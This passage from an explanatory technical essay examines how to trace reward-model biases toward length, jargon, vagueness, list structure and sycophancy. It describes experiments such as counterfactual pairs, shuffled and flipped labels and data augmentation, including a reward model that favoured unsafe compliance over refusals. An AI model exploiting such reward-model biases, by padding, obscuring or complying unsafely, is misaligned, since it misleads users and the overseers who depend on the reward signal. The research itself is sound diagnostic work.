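Even with that correction, the test can't separate the effect of a feature from the effect of whatever accompanies it. For example, lists often come with more detail, and the test can't separate the two.

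Some reward models are designed so that developers can see what they reward. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, place a sparse autoencoder at the middle layer of a Llama model, discard the later layers, and compute the reward as a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features. A developer can read the weight on a feature such as profanity and change it without affecting the scores of responses that don't activate that feature. This method doesn't show whether the weight came from the labels or the base model, and it works only for reward models built this way.

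### Scoring counterfactual pairs

A developer can score counterfactual pairs to find out whether a reward model responds to a particular feature itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* does this for five features: length, structure (mostly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

A language model that adds jargon to a response may also fix the grammar or change the tone, so comparing the original with a single rewrite doesn't isolate the effect of the jargon. The researchers therefore used double rewriting, in which GPT-4o wrote a response, rewrote it to add the feature being tested, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. They compared only the two rewrites, so that most side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

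The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature. The prompts for length, structure and jargon were short questions from LMArena, and those for sycophancy were invented questions that express an opinion. The prompts for vagueness were research questions about language processing, where a vague answer is clearly a fault. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Online workers in the United States and Britain judged four features, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves because it required expertise.

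The four reward models, two built from Gemma and two from Llama, disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. Choosing at random would produce 50% disagreement. Disagreement was lowest for structure, at 12.6%, and above 50% for jargon and vagueness. The correlation between how much of a feature a response had and whether it won averaged −0.12 for the human choices and +0.36 for the reward models' choices, so the models favored features that people mildly disliked.

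The reward models showed no strong preference for jargon. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for the human majority. A model that picked the version with more jargon at random 47.5% of the time would disagree with the judges about 49% of the time, so the reward models' choices carried almost no information about what the judges wanted.

#### Old annotators and new judges

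These judges didn't label the reward models' training data, so a disagreement with them doesn't show that a model learned the wrong preferences from that data. The researchers' counts from Skywork suggest that the explanation for these disagreements differs by feature.

When only one of two Skywork responses was structured, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. A reward model that learned only this would choose the structured version of every counterfactual pair. The four models chose it 89.5% of the time, about as often as the new judges did. In this case, the labels seem enough to explain the models' preference for structure.

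The training labels favoured the response with jargon 54.4% of the time. The reward models favoured it 47.5% of the time and the judges 20.9%, so the models seem to have roughly followed their training data. The labels may differ from the judges' choices because annotators were rewarding the expertise that often comes with technical language, which rewriting a simple answer in technical terms doesn't add. Or the original annotators may just have been more tolerant of jargon, or have judged more technical prompts. Asking them to label the counterfactual pairs would distinguish these explanations, but this is only a proposal and may be impossible for old datasets.

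The reward models' preference for length and vagueness is harder to explain. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and the vaguer one about 61%, whereas the new judges chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time. The training labels had about the same correlation with these features as the judges' choices did, so the Skywork labels don't seem to favour either feature directly. The remaining possible explanations are a feature that accompanies length or vagueness, the base model, or the other data that two of the models trained on.

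The reward models' apparent preference for vagueness may come from an accompanying feature, because the rewriting didn't fully isolate vagueness. In the example the researchers print, the specific response is continuous prose, while the vague one uses labelled points such as "Data Utilization". Since the reward models nearly always chose structured responses, they may have chosen this one for its layout.

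#### How far to trust the human majority

Three judgements per pair is a small number when people disagree. After removing ties, the researchers scored agreement as 1 for a unanimous verdict and two-thirds for a two-to-one verdict. Judges who tossed coins would score about 75%. The judges scored 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so the majority verdict on these features was little better than noise for any particular pair. Part of the 39.4% must therefore come from the judges. Agreement was higher for structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%).

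Majority votes also exaggerate mild preferences, though less than a reward model's choices do. If each judge has a 60% chance of preferring a response, a majority of three judges will prefer it 65% of the time.

The printed instruction for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing agreeable language. This is probably an editing mistake, since both people and models saw a clear difference between the versions, but it is still a reason to read some of the pairs before trusting the scores.

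A developer can also score the same pairs with the base model. If the base model already gives the vaguer version a higher probability per token, it is a more likely source of the reward model's preference. This is a proposal to extend what Christian and colleagues did with single words to longer texts, where probabilities also depend on how predictable the wording is. Comparing the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models on the pairs would be another easy check.

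### Retraining on a different base model or with shuffled labels

The remaining tests require training a second reward model with one thing changed. They take more compute but provide stronger evidence, because the developer knows what caused any difference beyond the normal variation between training runs. Training each version two or three times with different random seeds shows how large that variation is.

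Christian and colleagues published a test that changes the base model while keeping the data and settings the same. If the reward model's preference changes, the base model contributed to it. If it doesn't, the labels are the more likely source, but two base models can share a preference because most language models learn from similar text. Agreement between two base models is therefore weaker evidence than a difference.

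A developer could also train a reward model from the same base model with the labels shuffled at random across the pairs. Any preference that reliably remains can't have come from the labels, so it must come from the base model.

A preference that nearly disappears when the labels are shuffled is harder to interpret than one that remains. Suppose a reward model favours lists by 0.6 points on counterfactual pairs, but by only 0.1 when trained on shuffled labels. Informative labels must have sustained the preference. The base model may still have favoured lists at first, because training on random labels would have removed that preference too. The labels may also have sustained the preference by favouring something that accompanies lists.

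A large network can memorise shuffled labels if it trains on them for long enough, which may damage what it had learned before. The developer should keep to the same number of passes over the data as in the original training and check that the network hasn't fitted the shuffled labels.

### Flipping the labels on LMArena refusals

A developer can also reverse the labels on one feature instead of making all the labels uninformative. Movva and colleagues did this with refusals in LMArena's data. Their experiment is the best published demonstration that labels can drive a reward model's behaviour.

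Refusing a request has the largest effect of any feature found in LMArena, at −31 points. The pairs that activate this feature most strongly often contain one response that rightly refuses a toxic request and another that complies by giving unsafe content, and users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one. The feature is active in 16% of pairs, but a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%, so the feature also picks up weaker forms of reluctance.

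They trained one reward model on the original labels. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly the refusal feature was active, reversed the labels on the top 1,000 and trained again. The table shows accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

| Reward model | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Trained on the original labels | 8.9% |
| Trained with 1,000 labels flipped | 46.2% |

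A reward model whose scores were unrelated to safety would get around 25%, so a score of 8.9% shows that this one had learned to favour unsafe responses. Flipping the labels raised safety accuracy by 37 points, while scores on the other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error. The two LMArena releases that Movva and colleagues used contain roughly 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so the flipped labels were a small share of the data but had a large effect.

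The base model and the responses were the same both times, so the labels must account for the change. But flipping a label reverses the preference for everything that differs between the two responses. If refusals are usually shorter and less detailed than the responses they are paired with, the flipped labels also favor those traits. A useful control would be to flip the labels on 1,000 other pairs that have similar differences in length and detail but contain no refusals. If safety accuracy barely changed in that control, the labels on refusals would be the likely cause of the original change.

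Flipping the labels works as a test but isn't necessarily a good remedy, because the flipped labels record that users preferred a refusal when they actually preferred the unsafe answer. Developers may have good reasons to overrule those users, but they are then training on their own policy and should say so. Leaving the pairs out is more modest, though the reward model's preference would then depend on the base model and the other pairs.

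The same labels affect how LMArena ranks finished language models. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with the 1,000 labels flipped, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A ranking based on users' votes can therefore partly reflect how often a model refuses.

### Adding pairs that separate features

Flipping can't separate the effect of a feature from the effects of features that usually accompany it, so a developer who suspects an accompanying feature needs pairs in which the two don't occur together. In the earlier example of sustainable and expensive suggestions, each new pair would compare a cheap sustainable option with an expensive conventional one. Annotators label these pairs, and the developer retrains the model on them too. If the retrained model penalizes cost instead of sustainability, the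 annotators had been objecting to the cost. This full version of the test is a proposal.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses a method the researchers call counterfactual data augmentation. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. The chosen response stayed the same and still counted as the winner, so the new pairs needed no labeling. The researchers then trained four reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, adding 250 ordinary examples for structure and jargon.

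The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in how often the models choose it | Change in disagreement with the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
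| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and overall scores on an earlier version of RewardBench hardly changed. Only the reductions for vagueness and jargon are unlikely to be due to chance. A model trained on the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness together improved on all three by similar amounts.

The results for structure and sycophancy show a weakness in the design, which is that training pushes a feature's weight down whether or not it was too high. This happens because the feature loses in every new pair, so p is zero in the slope σ(w) − p. Before this training, the reward models already matched the judges on structure and put slightly less weight on sycophancy than the judges did.

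Adding the feature to the chosen response in half of the new pairs would bring p to one half and push the weight towards zero instead. That would suit a developer who wants the model to ignore the feature. Matching what people want requires labelling the new pairs.

This experiment is also a limited test of where a preference came from. Enough pairs that penalise jargon will reduce a preference for jargon whether it came from the labels, an accompanying feature or the base model. The improvement shows that more data can correct the preference but doesn't identify its cause.

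### From the results to a remedy

The right remedy depends on the source of the reward model's preference. Relabelling the old pairs wastes money if the responses within each pair never differ on the feature. New responses won't help much if annotators want the feature that the developer wants to remove, and changing the base model won't help for long if the labels favour the feature.

No single test identifies what is driving a reward model, so it makes sense to start with tests that don't require retraining, and retrain only if they leave open a question that affects the choice of remedy. The table matches combinations of results to their most likely explanations. It assumes that the developer has enough informative pairs to trust a weight near zero, and has checked that the weight isn't near zero because annotators with opposite tastes cancel each other out.

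| Pattern of results | Likely source | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly any training pairs differ on the feature, and the preference survives shuffled labels | Base model | New responses that differ on the feature, with labels, or a different base model |
| Many pairs differ and the labels are evenly split, but the preference changes with the base model | Base model, which training has only partly corrected | A different base model, or more labelled pairs that differ on the feature |
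| The labels and the model's predicted probabilities favour the feature about equally, and the same annotators favour it in counterfactual pairs | Labels that favour the feature itself | None if the developer wants the preference, otherwise new labels from other people or under other instructions |
| The labels favour the feature in ordinary pairs, but the same annotators don't favour it in counterfactual pairs, while the model does in both | Labels that favour an accompanying feature | New responses that separate the two features, with labels |
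| Flipping the labels on the feature reverses the preference, and flipping similar pairs without it does not | Labels on that feature | New labels, or leaving those pairs out |
| Two features always change together in the training pairs | Impossible to tell from these pairs | New responses that separate the two features, with labels |
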